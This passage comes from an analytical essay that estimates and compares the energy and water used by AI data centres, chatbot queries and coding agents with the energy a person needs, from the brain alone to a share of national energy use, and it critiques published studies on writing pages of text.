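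Published totals rarely make this distinction clear. Willison (2026), a software developer who collects such figures on his blog, reports that Google used 10.9 billion gallons of water in 2025, or about 41 billion litres. Company totals like this usually cover the company's own sites and leave out the power stations. Willison also quotes the writer Andy Masley, who estimates that all US data centres used 200 to 250 million gallons a day in 2023, about 0.2% of the fresh water the country consumes. Masley's figures imply that AI accounted for only about 10 million gallons of that. AI's share has probably risen a good deal since.

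The figures for a single answer are much further apart. Altman gave 0.000085 gallons for an average ChatGPT query, which is about a third of a millilitre. Mistral gave 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer, about 140 times as much. Mistral's analysis covers the model's whole life cycle, including the servers' electricity, while Altman didn't explain his water or energy figures. Differences in what the figures cover probably don't explain the whole gap. At 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, 45 millilitres would correspond to more than 20 Wh, far above the few tenths of a watt-hour that other estimates give for a short answer.

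### Charging the hardware to the task

Making a server also takes energy, from melting silicon to shipping the finished machine. This is its embodied energy. To charge a fair share of it to a task, divide it by the hours of useful work the machine will do in its life, then multiply by the hours the task takes:

E_hardware = M × t / (L × u)

M is the embodied energy of one accelerator plus its share of the server's, t is the number of hours the task occupies the accelerator, L is the accelerator's useful life in hours, and u is its utilisation, the fraction of that life it spends working.

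M is the hardest term to estimate. Newkirk and colleagues note that estimates of the emissions from making computing hardware are very uncertain, and those they cite are in carbon rather than energy. Earlier studies of business computers attributed 2% to 8% of lifetime emissions to manufacture. For Google's TPUs the share was about 10%, or 30% after allowing for the company's purchases of carbon-free power. Those purchases changed only the emissions from running the chips. The factories used the same energy in both cases, so manufacture's share of emissions is a poor guide to its share of energy.

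Suppose M is 2,000 kWh for an H100 and its share of the server. If the chip lasts three years and works 60% of the time, it works 15,768 hours, each carrying 127 Wh of embodied energy. If it lasts six years, each hour carries 63 Wh. At the power Newkirk and colleagues measured and a PUE of 1.2, running the chip takes about 1,160 Wh an hour, so making it adds 11% over a three-year life and 5% over six. Hausfather's 170 kWh would rise by about 19 kWh in the first case and 9 kWh in the second. Utilisation matters as much as lifespan. A chip that lasts six years but works only 30% of the time carries the same 127 Wh an hour as one that lasts three years and works 60% of the time.

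Replacing a chip that still works often uses less energy than keeping it. The IEA reports that leading AI chips have improved their performance per watt by 30% to 40% a year over the past decade. At 35% a year, a chip bought three years later does about 2.5 times as much work with the same electricity. The old chip would need 1,160 Wh for an hour's work. A new one with the same power draw and embodied energy would do that work for about 520 Wh, less than half as much, including the energy of making it. Operators have a further reason to replace old chips at a site that can't get more power, because new chips do more work with the power available.

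Hardware takes raw materials as well as energy. In Mistral's analysis, which Willison reproduces, making and disposing of the servers accounted for 11% of greenhouse gas emissions but 61% of the use of raw materials. Replacing chips every three years instead of every six saves electricity but roughly doubles the demand for new ones.

### The world total, now and in 2030

Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The IEA reports that electricity use at AI-focused sites, meaning those with large numbers of accelerators, grew by 50%.

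The IEA's projections for 2030 give a rough idea of AI's share in 2025. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a slide presentation for the IEA, shows electricity use tripling at AI-focused sites and growing by 40% at conventional ones. The total goes from 485 to 950 TWh, so if A is the AI-focused part in 2025,

3A + 1.4 × (485 − A) = 950

and A is about 170 TWh. The IEA's longer report has AI-focused sites more than tripling to around 465 TWh, which implies a little under 155 TWh in 2025. Either way it was about a third of the total. The match with AI itself is loose, since conventional sites run some AI and AI-focused ones can run other software.

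Very little of this can be ordinary chat. The IEA calculates that 10 billion queries a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, would use less than 4 TWh a year. The rest presumably goes to training, video and agents, but the companies don't publish the split. Agents could account for a lot of it, since 160 TWh would be enough for about 145 million people to use them at Hausfather's rate.

The projected 950 TWh in 2030 would be about 3% of the world's electricity, an average draw of 108 GW. The IEA bases this projection on the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship, and assumes that yearly shipments of accelerators will be 2.2 times as high in 2030 as in 2025. The forecast is therefore only as good as the industry's own expectations, but it avoids counting announced projects that may never be built. In Texas, large customers waiting for a grid connection, most of them data centres, had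 asked for more than 230 GW by January 2026. The state's record demand is 85 GW, so most of those projects will probably never be built as proposed.

### What limits new sites

A developer can build a data centre in one or two years, but the IEA's 2026 figures show that much of what it depends on takes longer.

| What a new site needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years, sometimes more |
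| Grid connection | as long as 5–10 years in many places |
| More memory chips, from a new factory | about 2 years to bring the factory into operation |

For a single site, the grid connection is usually the main problem. In its 2025 report, the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data centre capacity planned by 2030. Gas turbines are meant to avoid this delay, but buyers have to wait for them too. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, and the leading manufacturers can make only 50 to 60 GW a year. Data centres were not the main cause of the surge. Only about a tenth of the turbines ordered in the United States could be traced directly to them, although utilities were probably buying many of the others partly to serve them.

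The IEA also used satellite images to track 50 GW of on-site power plants planned for data centres. In February 2026, three-quarters of that capacity had not reached site preparation, and about 5% was complete, the same share as a year earlier. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity worldwide by 2030. Much of that would be spare turbines, so it would support only about 9 to 20 GW of demand.

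Worldwide, memory chips currently look like a tighter limit than the grid. Each accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that takes three times as much silicon wafer per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Analysts it cites estimate that current production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year until then. The IEA's central projection already assumes building at close to that rate, so there is little room for faster growth, even if the grid could support it.

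Money could become a limit too. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the computers, and Epoch AI's estimate of $58 billion for the finished Colossus 2 comes to about $38,000 per kilowatt. The largest operators' spending plans for 2026 would take almost all the cash their businesses generate, and they are borrowing more.

The biggest projects have kept growing despite these constraints. The IEA tracked 21 very large AI sites in the United States and found that their estimated capacity had tripled in eighteen months, to more than 6 GW. Companies with enough money can order turbines and chips early and choose places where power is available. Smaller developers then wait longer for what is left.

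## Adding up what a person needs

A person's energy use ranges from 20 W, if we count only the brain, to about 9,000 W, if we count an American's share of all the energy the country uses. The table lists the main ways of counting and the part of an AI system that is a fair comparison for each.

| What we count | Average power per person | Fair match on the AI side |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | about 20 W | The accelerator chip alone |
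| Whole body | 97–121 W | The server and its share of the cooling |
| Body and food production | about 170 W or more | The same, plus losses at the power station |
| Decent standard of living | 485 W or more, besides the energy in food | The data centre, plus the energy of building and equipping it |
| Everything the country uses | about 2,500 W (world average), 9,100 W (United States) | The AI industry and its whole supply chain |

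### Brain and body

The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy. Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, puts the brain's power use at 20 W, which is ten times as much per gram as muscle uses. That takes about 400 kcal of food a day. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives a lower estimate of 12 W.

The brain uses only part of its 20 W for whatever the person is thinking about, since it also handles sight, hearing and regulation of the body. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) argues that we should count the full 20 W because these other processes are not optional. That seems right, but the same argument applies to the heart and lungs. The brain-only figure is therefore misleading when comparing a person with a working AI system, though it is useful for comparing a brain with a chip.

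For the whole body, we can start from food. An adult eats roughly 2,000 to 2,500 kcal a day. A kilocalorie is 4,184 joules and a day is 86,400 seconds, so

2,000 × 4,184 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 97 W

and 2,500 kcal gives 121 W. Researchers can also measure energy use directly. In the doubly labelled water method, people drink water containing heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body only in water, but some of the oxygen leaves in carbon dioxide. The difference shows how much carbon dioxide the person has produced, and so how much energy they have used.

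*Daily Energy Expenditure through the Human Life Course* (Pontzer, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) analysed such measurements for people aged 8 days to 95 years. After adjustment for fat-free body mass, energy use stayed level from about 20 to 60, then declined. A single figure of about 100 W is therefore reasonable for most adults, although larger people use more.

Usually 50% to 70% of this energy goes on keeping the body alive at rest. The body still needs it during sleep, which takes up about seven to nine hours of an adult's day. A 100 W body uses 2.4 kWh a day whether or not it does any work. Averaged over only the hours of an eight-hour working day, that is 300 W.

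### Food, water, shelter and medicine

The body's 100 W is the energy in the food it uses, excluding the energy spent producing that food. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) allows 3 kJ for producing and supplying each kilocalorie. Since a kilocalorie is about 4.2 kJ, producing and supplying the food takes nearly three-quarters as much energy as the food provides. At 2,000 kcal a day, this adds 69 W. Neither figure includes the sunlight that the crops absorb, just as the electricity figure for a solar-powered data centre excludes the sunlight falling on the panels.

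The 3 kJ comes from a model of the year 2050 that assumes the most efficient technology available, little food waste and few animal products. A typical diet in a rich country today probably takes a good deal more.

Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimated the least energy that would give everyone in the world a decent material standard of living, including the energy used to produce food. They started from an existing list of requirements, such as housing, clean water and schooling, decided how much of each a person needs, and multiplied that amount by the energy needed to provide each unit. For example, four kilograms of new clothes a year at 100 MJ per kilogram come to 400 MJ a year, or about 13 W.

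The world average came to 15.3 gigajoules (GJ) a year, or 485 W. The table gives the results for each need in watts, and the rows don't add up exactly because they are rounded.

| Need | What the model allows each person | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Production and supply of 2,000–2,150 kcal a day, cooking, refrigeration | 95 W |
| Travel | 5,000–15,000 km a year, including vehicles, roads and railways | 95 W |
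| Housing | 15 square metres, with construction, heating, cooling and light | 48 W |
| Water and waste | 50 litres a day, 20 of them heated, and waste collection | 48 W |
| Health care | Hospitals, medicines and emergency transport | 48 W |
| Clothes, schools, phones and computers | Clothes and washing, 10 square metres of school per pupil, a phone for everyone over ten, a laptop per household | about 60 W |
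| Shared systems | Power supply equipment, shops and freight | 95 W |

The total does not include the energy in the food itself, so adding the body brings it to about 585 W.

Heating the 20 litres of washing water takes 32 W, which is more than the brain uses. A 100 MW data centre whose cooling towers evaporated 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour would use as much water in a day as 72,000 people using 50 litres each. The comparison isn't exact, because most household water flows back through the drains, while evaporated water leaves the area. It also leaves out the water used to grow food.

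The figure for health care is an average, but hardly anyone uses care evenly over time. A person may need almost none for years and then a great deal within a week, so the hospital has to exist beforehand. A data centre's backup generators also have to be in place before they are needed.

The 485 W figure is optimistic because it assumes that households have four people and that well-insulated new buildings replace all existing ones. With smaller households, more flying and more meat, the total rises to about 24 GJ a year, or 760 W. With less advanced technology instead, it rises to 26 GJ, or 820 W, and with both sets of changes to about 40 GJ, or 1,270 W. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues also point out that this kind of model tends to give low results, since it is easier to leave out something essential than to count it twice.

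People can survive on far less than 485 W. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5 GJ a year, or 160 W, for each forager in the late Old Stone Age, including food and cooking fuel. That was enough to stay alive and raise children, but it didn't cover hospitals or schools, and foraging could support less than 1% of today's population. The 485 W figure therefore depends on a standard of living that people have chosen, and a different list of requirements would give a different number.

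### A share of the whole economy

*Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) gives total energy use in the United States in 2019 as 79,897 kWh per person. That is an average of 9.1 kW, which the paper rounds up to 10 kW. The world average is 80 GJ per person a year, or about 2.5 kW.

Much of this energy goes beyond what people need. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues review research that finds that measures such as life expectancy stop improving much once a country uses more than 100 to 150 GJ per person a year, or 3.2 to 4.8 kW. Americans use about twice that. A high average also doesn't guarantee that everyone's needs are met, because some people use far more than others.

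National figures are also hard to compare with a data centre's electricity use. They usually measure primary energy, which includes the heat lost when a power station burns fuel, while an electricity meter measures only what reaches the site. The 485 W for decent living is final energy, the energy delivered to the user, so it is closer to a meter reading. National totals usually leave out the energy other countries use to make imported goods. They also include the country's own data centres, so using them to compare "an American" with "an AI" counts some of the AI's electricity on both sides.

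The decent-living figure is a better measure of what a person needs than the whole-economy figure, which suits questions about how people in a given country live now.

### Other people

Energy figures leave out people's need for other people. This need is most obvious in childhood. Pontzer and colleagues found that at about one year old, children use roughly 50% more energy than adults relative to their fat-free mass, and that the difference disappears only at around 20. Children need the most energy for their size when they are least able to find food. Somebody has to feed them, keep them safe and teach them to talk. The model of decent living includes the energy schools use but not the attention teachers give, which can't be measured in watts.

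Adults can live alone, but they do better with company. *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010) combined 148 studies that had recorded people's social ties and then tracked who died. It excluded studies of deaths from suicide or injury to focus on disease. The studies followed 308,849 people, with an average age of 64, for an average of 7.5 years, during which 29% died. The paper found that people with stronger social ties had 1.5 times the odds of surviving (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 1.59).

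A 50% increase in the odds of survival is a smaller increase in the number of people who survive. If two-thirds of people with weak ties survive, their odds are 2 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 3 to 1, so three-quarters survive, or about eight more people in every hundred. This is a large effect for public health, though far smaller than the effect of going without water.

The results varied widely between studies, partly because researchers measured social ties in different ways. Detailed measures of how involved people were with others gave an odds ratio of 1.91. Someone who lives alone may have plenty of friends, and asking only whether people lived alone gave an odds ratio of 1.19, with a confidence interval that included no effect.

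It is harder to show that social ties cause people to live longer. Friends and relatives could plausibly have this effect by easing stress, encouraging healthy habits and helping a patient keep to a treatment. But illness can also isolate people, and researchers can't assign anyone at random to be lonely. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues note that most of the studies followed ordinary residents rather than patients, and that people's health at the start made no clear difference to the result, which suggests that illness is not the whole explanation. However, when a study reported several results, they used the one with the fewest statistical controls, which probably raised their estimate. They argue that the true effect may be larger, since many studies used crude measures and counted bad relationships along with good ones.

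Later work generally supports the link but often finds a weaker one. Loneliness, the feeling of lacking company, seems to matter less than isolation, the actual lack of contact. *Loneliness without an epidemic* summarises an analysis of 90 studies with 2.2 million people, which found that isolated people had about a 32% higher risk of death and lonely people a 14% higher risk. *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone* (Nakou, Dragioti and colleagues, 2025) also found a 14% higher risk with loneliness among older adults. But the researchers calculated that a new study could find anything from an 11% lower risk to a 46% higher one, and they saw signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished.

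Estimates of how strongly isolation is linked to death rates vary between studies. *Social isolation and loneliness and their association with all-cause mortality* (Løvsletten and Brenn, 2024) used data on almost 18,000 people in Norway aged 25 to 69, followed for up to 29 years. The most isolated women had a 37% higher death rate than the least isolated women, and for men the difference was 41%. *Social Isolation and Mortality in Older Adults in Sweden* (Wolde and Miao Jonasson, 2025) found a difference of only 17% among 36,490 older people.

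Some evidence also suggests that illness accounts for part of the effect. *Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States* compared adults whose medical records included a diagnosis of loneliness with similar adults whose records did not. The lonely group's death rate was 52% higher over the first year but 29% higher over five years. We would expect the gap to be widest soon after the diagnosis if some of the lonely people were already seriously ill. In *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), the World Health Organization links loneliness to more than 871,000 deaths a year. If illness explains part of that link, preventing loneliness would prevent fewer deaths than this total.

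People depend on others for knowledge too. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich discusses several groups of stranded explorers in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One group, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King, ran short of supplies in 1861 at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long made a living. The Yandruwandha ground flour from the spore cases of a fern called nardoo. The explorers gathered and ate nardoo too, but they seem to have skipped preparation steps that make it safe. Burke and Wills grew weaker on a steady diet of it and died. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

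Hunger and exhaustion had already weakened the men, so we can't put their deaths down to nardoo alone. Still, the case supports Henrich's argument that people survive mainly on know-how built up over generations, which a clever adult can't all work out in time. A healthy person surrounded by food may therefore not be self-sufficient. The smallest self-sufficient group of people is a community that can raise children and pass on what it knows.

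### How the two kinds of need differ

An AI system does not need company or a childhood, but in other ways it depends on people more continuously than an adult does.

| | A person | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Form of energy | Food, which must also supply protein, vitamins and minerals | Electricity from any source, at a steady voltage |
| Interruption | Death after minutes without air, days without water or weeks without food | An immediate stop if backup power fails, but the stored weights survive and can run again |
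| Repair | The body heals many injuries itself, given food and rest | A broken chip stays broken; software may move the work elsewhere until a technician replaces it |
| Reproduction | Nine months of pregnancy and many years of care | Copying a file, plus another machine to run the copy |
| Dependence on others | Complete in infancy; later for care, company and know-how | Constant, for power, repairs and new parts; no known need for company |

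The body also stores far more energy for its size than a data centre does. A kilogram of body fat holds roughly 9 kWh, so ten spare kilograms could in principle supply a 100 W body for five weeks. A data centre's batteries typically last for minutes, and its generators run only while they have fuel.

### Data centres measured in people

Dividing a data centre's power by 100 W gives the number of human bodies that use energy at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at Colossus 2 has a capacity of about 946 MW, which matches about 9.5 million people. The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW, which matches about 550 million people, or roughly one in fifteen. AI-focused sites used about a third of that energy, matching about 180 million people.

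These numbers change enormously if we count something other than the body.

| What we count for each person | People matching Colossus 2 | People matching all data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, 20 W | 47 million | 2.8 billion |
| Body, 100 W | 9.5 million | 550 million |
| Decent living, 485 W | 2 million | 110 million |
| United States economy, 9,100 W | 100,000 | 6 million |

Colossus 2 needs about as much power as the brains of 47 million people or the lifestyles of 100,000 Americans. The figure for Americans is less reliable because it compares the site's electricity with their primary energy use. If a 40% efficient power station supplied that electricity, Colossus 2 would need about 2.4 GW of fuel, enough for 260,000 Americans.

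The figures for Colossus 2 also assume that it runs at full capacity, while those for people are averages over day and night. If its computers ran at 75% of capacity on average, they would use as much power as about 7 million bodies instead of 9.5 million. The world total is already an average, so it needs no correction. If data centres use the 950 TWh that the IEA projects for 2030, they will use as much power as about 1.1 billion bodies, or roughly one body for every eight people.

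## Comparing a person and an AI on the same task

Colossus 2 uses energy as fast as 9.5 million human bodies, but that number ignores what the site and the people get done. To bring in the output, we can compare a person and an AI on one task, in four steps:

1. Fix the output and how good it has to be.
2. Draw the boundary in about the same place on both sides, for example the body on one and the server with its cooling on the other.
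3. Count every attempt the AI makes, and the time a person spends instructing it and checking the result.
4. Work out whether the person's energy use would really fall if the AI did the job.

Suppose a person needs t hours to do the task alone, or h hours to instruct an AI and check its work. P is the person's power within the chosen boundary, E is the energy the AI uses per attempt, and n is the number of attempts. The AI route uses less energy if

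n × E < P × (t − h)

This comparison is easy to bias. A large P favours the AI, and so does leaving out h. The two main studies of writing, both from 2024, leave h out of their headline results and use very different values of P.

### Two estimates for a page of text

In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) reported that AI systems emit 130 to 1,500 times less greenhouse gas per page than human writers. They took a writing speed of 300 words an hour from a magazine article about Mark Twain's output and didn't observe anyone writing. At that speed, a 250-word page takes 50 minutes. The average US resident's emissions are 15 tonnes a year, or 1.7 kg an hour, which comes to about 1,400 g for the page. For a resident of India, at 1.9 tonnes a year, the page comes to about 180 g.

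An informal online estimate for ChatGPT was 0.38 g per query. Tomlinson and colleagues added 1.84 g for each query's share of the model's training, for a total of 2.2 g. The figure for BLOOM, an open model of similar size, was 1.6 g.

Their ratios don't quite follow from these figures. If one query produces one page, the ratio is 1,400 g divided by 2.2 g, or about 640, but they report 1,100 for ChatGPT compared with an American. More than a page per query would raise the ratio, but the query they timed produced 292 words, which explains only a small part of the gap.

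The calculation for illustrations is even rougher. Tomlinson and colleagues divided the average price of a commissioned illustration, $200, by an average hourly rate of $62.50 to get 3.2 hours of work, which comes to 5,500 g for an American illustrator. For the image generator Midjourney, they used its chief executive's remark that an image might take five, ten or fifty quadrillion operations. They chose fifty and assumed an A100 chip running at full speed, which gives 40 seconds of work and 1.9 g. The reported ratio of 2,900 compares emissions from everything in the illustrator's life with emissions from the chip alone.

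Later in 2024, Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues repeated the comparison with more cautious assumptions in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*. They compared a person with Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, on writing a 500-word page, which takes the person an hour and 40 minutes at the same 300 words an hour. For the model, they started from a published figure of 8 Wh of GPU energy for an answer of more than 350 tokens and raised it to 10 Wh for a longer text. Adding the energy used by the rest of the server and multiplying by a PUE of 1.17 gave 19.5 Wh.

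The figure for the person includes only household electricity. An American's share averages about 507 W, so writing the page takes a person there 850 Wh, 44 times as much as Llama-3-70B uses. An Indian resident's share averages about 40 W, which gives a ratio of 3.4.

Ren and colleagues report overall ratios of 40 to 150 for the United States and 3.4 to 16 for India, but these ranges mix four measures. The American ratio was 40 for water, 44 for energy, 53 for carbon and 150 for cost. The highest number in each range is the cost ratio, which compares the minimum wage with the price of GPT-4-32k. That model was then OpenAI's most expensive option, and the energy calculation used a different one.

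The table shows how much the energy ratio depends on what counts as the person's energy. Ren and colleagues calculated the rows for electricity and for all energy. The other two rows use the same method, with 20 W for the brain and 100 W for the body.

| What counts for the person | Power | Energy for 500 words | Ratio to Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 W | 33 Wh | 1.7 |
| Household electricity, India | 40 W | 66 Wh | 3.4 |
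| Whole body | 100 W | 167 Wh | 9 |
| Household electricity, United States | 507 W | 850 Wh | 44 |
| All energy used in the United States, per person | 10,100 W | 16,800 Wh | 860 |

The Indian figure of 40 W is less than half of what a person's own body uses. The ratio is low because the figure counts electricity but not the energy in food. The last row has a different problem, because it compares primary energy with a data centre's electricity. If a 40% efficient power station supplied that electricity, Llama-3-70B would need about 49 Wh of fuel per page and the ratio would fall from 860 to about 340.

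The 19.5 Wh figure looks too high for a busy commercial server. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that larger models use 0.31 Wh for 300 tokens, which would put a 500-word page at about 0.7 Wh and raise the American household ratio from 44 to about 1,200. Ren and colleagues also got very high ratios with a much smaller model, Gemma-2B-it, which needed only 0.24 Wh per page, about 3,500 times less than the American. But they didn't adjust for quality, and a model with two billion weights probably couldn't write most of the pages that people are paid to write.

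### Charging a page with part of a life

Stefan Pauliuk criticised the earlier of the two studies on the website of the International Society for Industrial Ecology, in *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*. LCA stands for life-cycle assessment, a method of adding up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to waste. Pauliuk objected to how Tomlinson and colleagues had reached their result, but he didn't dispute its direction and expected an AI to produce text more efficiently than a person.

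His main complaint was that a person's yearly footprint includes "holiday travels, the heating and cooling of the home" and public services, none of which helps to write a page. He would accept counting the writer's food and the office space the writer uses. Food, including the energy to produce it, comes to about 170 W and a laptop to about 75 W, so a 250-word page would take about 200 Wh plus the office. Counting the writer's share of all US energy use instead gives 8,400 Wh.

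Pauliuk also pointed out that Tomlinson and colleagues had not listed what they included for the person and for the AI, and that their AI figures left out memory, network switches, cooling and buildings. Ren and colleagues partly fixed this by counting the whole server and the cooling, and by doubling the AI's carbon and water figures to allow for making the hardware. They did not do the same for its energy figure.

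They did not change their position on the main complaint. They argue that an employer is "effectively renting a portion of that person's life". A salary has to support the worker's whole life, not just pay for the calories burned while typing, and they think environmental accounting should follow the same principle. Otherwise companies could ignore much of what their workers need in order to work.

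That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility for emissions, but it doesn't lead to a single number. If 40 hours of pay support all 168 hours of the week, each working hour should arguably include 4.2 hours of the worker's energy use, but Ren and colleagues count only one. By their own reasoning, their ratio of 44 could be about 185, or more if the salary also supports children.

The method can also count the same energy twice. If the energy used to heat a writer's home is included in both the page's footprint and the household's, adding up all the pages and households gives more than the total energy used. Leaving the heating out of one of the two totals avoids this, but someone studying a single page can't enforce that.

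More importantly, people still eat and heat their homes when ChatGPT writes the page for them. The whole-life figure shows how much energy supports a person during 50 minutes of work, not how much they would save by using ChatGPT instead. Tomlinson and colleagues encourage people to use AI for writing partly because it is "likely to be less environmentally impactful", but their whole-life figure doesn't support that advice.

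### Joules per word

Counting only the brain's energy is one way to keep holidays and home heating out of the comparison. Olin-Ammentorp did this for speech, calculating that a person who speaks 200 words a minute with a brain running on 20 W uses 6 joules per word. He took the energy per token of 12 language models running on Nvidia chips from a public benchmark and assumed two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than the speaker's brain. The difference would have been larger at OpenAI's average of about 1.3 tokens per English word.

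The models owe this result to sharing. Olin-Ammentorp approximates the energy per token as

E(b) = (m × b + k) / b

where b is the number of requests the chip handles together, m is the energy each request adds and k is the fixed energy of loading the weights. Suppose m is 1 joule and k is 50. A chip serving 50 people uses 2 joules per token, but a chip serving one person uses 51. A brain handles one conversation at a time and has no such penalty. A model that is efficient in a busy data centre could therefore lose to a speaker if it ran on a home computer for one user.

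To compare a model with a whole body, we have to add the energy used by the rest of the server and its cooling to that of the accelerators. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates of AI energy use, does this by multiplying the accelerators' energy by 1.72, a ratio taken from Google's figures. This conversion is imperfect because it can't correct for how busy or efficient the machines were. It turns Google's accelerator-only figure of 0.10 Wh into 0.17 Wh, well short of the full 0.24 Wh.

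Writing takes far more energy per word than speaking because it is about 40 times slower. A person writing 300 words an hour spends 12 seconds on each word.

| What counts for the person | Speaking, 200 words a minute | Writing, 300 words an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, 20 W | 6 J | 240 J |
| Body, 100 W | 30 J | 1,200 J |
| Share of all US energy, 10,100 W | about 3,000 J | about 121,000 J |

The last row uses Ren and colleagues' figure for 2022, which is about a tenth higher than the 9,100 W for 2019.

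Oviedo and colleagues' figure of 0.31 Wh for a 300-token answer works out to about 5 J per word, including the server and building. Ren and colleagues' figure for Llama-3-70B works out to 140 J per word. A person's body uses about six times as much energy per word as the lower figure when speaking, but less than the higher one. When writing at 300 words an hour, it uses more energy per word than either AI figure.

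Hidden reasoning reduces the AI's energy advantage. If a model used 3.91 Wh to generate 5,000 tokens but showed the user only 225 words, each visible word would take about 63 J, still about a nineteenth of the energy a person's body uses per written word.

### Making the outputs equal

A joule-per-word comparison treats all words as equally useful. A person writing at twelve seconds per word is also thinking, checking and revising, whereas a chatbot's draft may need all of that afterwards. Pauliuk made this objection to Tomlinson and colleagues, arguing that a writer's average speed over a long period already includes corrections, while their AI figure covers a single query. Their paper had already explained that it left out revision because both human and AI text need it. That is reasonable only if both need about the same amount, which they didn't test.

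Quality is easier to hold constant in software because a program can be run against tests. Between 15 and 29 October 2026, in *WFDB-x*, agents running Claude Opus 5.5 translated a package for reading heart and other medical recordings from the programming language C into seven languages. All seven versions had to match the results of the original, which people had written, on 1,098 test cases, plus 877 more for an optional mode that keeps the original's quirks. A person doing the same translation could have faced the same tests. Passing them is strong evidence, but not proof, that the programs agree, and nobody inspected every one of the 254,000 lines.

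Two programs that give the same answers may use different amounts of energy. *Evaluating the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) compared code from 20 models with human-written solutions to 878 programming problems. On average, the human solutions were about 1.17 times as energy-efficient as code from DeepSeek-v3, which was among the most efficient models. If a server drew 100 W running a human-written program, an equivalent program that used 17% more would add 17 W. Over nine hours, that would be about 150 Wh, as much as Hausfather's agents used per prompt.

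The result may not hold for current models, and those human solutions were reference answers rather than ordinary programmers' work. In *WFDB-x*, the C++, Rust and Julia versions read whole recordings 1.5 to 6.9 times as fast as the human-written original, mainly because they read the data in larger blocks. The R version was slower than the original on every operation tested. If a program will run millions of times, its efficiency matters far more than the energy used to write it.

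Better results can also take more energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) ran several software tasks with different numbers of agents on different hardware. In 11 of the 15 combinations of task and hardware, the set-up without agents used the least energy, and the multi-agent set-up never did. But the multi-agent set-up had the highest average accuracy score for finding security flaws. If the job requires that accuracy, the set-ups that used less energy haven't done the same task.

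### Counting attempts and supervision

If every attempt takes about the same energy E and a fraction p of attempts succeed, each success takes E/p on average. An agent that uses 150 Wh per attempt and succeeds one time in three uses 450 Wh per finished task.

Failed runs can use a lot of energy because an agent may work for a long time before it stops. *AgentStop* (2026) studied small models running on consumer devices and found that a failed coding task wasted about 3.0 Wh on average, compared with 0.35 Wh for a failed question that required a web search. The first ten steps used nearly 60% of the energy for coding, so stopping a failing run saves much energy only if software recognises it early.

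Pauliuk made a similar point about text. Because AI text is cheap, he expected people to generate many drafts and choose one, so one AI page would rarely replace one human page. At 5 J per word, ten drafts of a 250-word page use only about 3.5 Wh, and the time someone spends reading them matters much more.

Tomlinson and colleagues note in passing that an American who takes a minute to write the query and waits four seconds for the answer accounts for about 30 g of emissions in that time, roughly 15 times as much as the AI. They didn't include this in their ratio of the human writer's emissions to the AI's. Including it brings the total for the AI route to about 32 g and lowers the ratio for ChatGPT from about 640 to 44. Ten minutes of checking would bring it below five. If the emissions from a person's whole life are counted against their working time, the AI's user has the same emissions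 per minute as the writer.

### What agents have changed

The writing studies describe a model that answers once. Their ratios are now mainly of historical interest, because people increasingly give agents jobs that take hundreds of model calls.

Bahi estimates that a developer's whole day of agent use takes 2,150 Wh, with a range of 1,200 to 5,900 Wh. The developer's body uses about 2,400 Wh in the same 24 hours. The agent estimate is based entirely on Couch's and Hausfather's logs, and Bahi calls the agent values the least certain in the database.

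Hausfather's average prompt uses 150 Wh, which equals 1.5 hours of a body's energy or 54 seconds of an American's share of all US energy. The agent therefore uses less energy than the person if it saves a minute of work, counting the person's share of all US energy, or more than an hour and a half, counting only the body's energy. Some prompts to a coding agent do save that much work, but others make only small changes, such as relabeling a chart.

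The largest jobs are harder to judge. The *WFDB-x* agents used an estimated 260 kWh, based on Couch's figures for energy per token. The developer sent 250 messages, so the agents used about 1,040 Wh per message, seven times Hausfather's average. A main agent assigned tasks to 166 sub-agent sessions, and together they made 18,655 model calls.

At 100 W, a body uses 260 kWh in 2,600 hours, or 65 forty-hour weeks. Counting only the body's energy, a programmer would have to write almost 100 lines an hour, including tests and comments, for all 65 weeks to match the agents. Few people could keep that up, so the agents may well have used less energy than the body of someone doing the same translation by hand. An American's share of the whole economy's energy use reaches 260 kWh in only about 26 hours.

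But the estimate leaves out several things that the finished software needed. A second AI system reviewed the code, using about 46 million tokens. The computers that built and tested the programs also used electricity. The developer set the requirements and checked the work at each stage, but the paper doesn't report his hours. Before that, he and his team had done coding and design work. However, the figure for energy per token may be too high, because Couch derived it from older prices for cached tokens.

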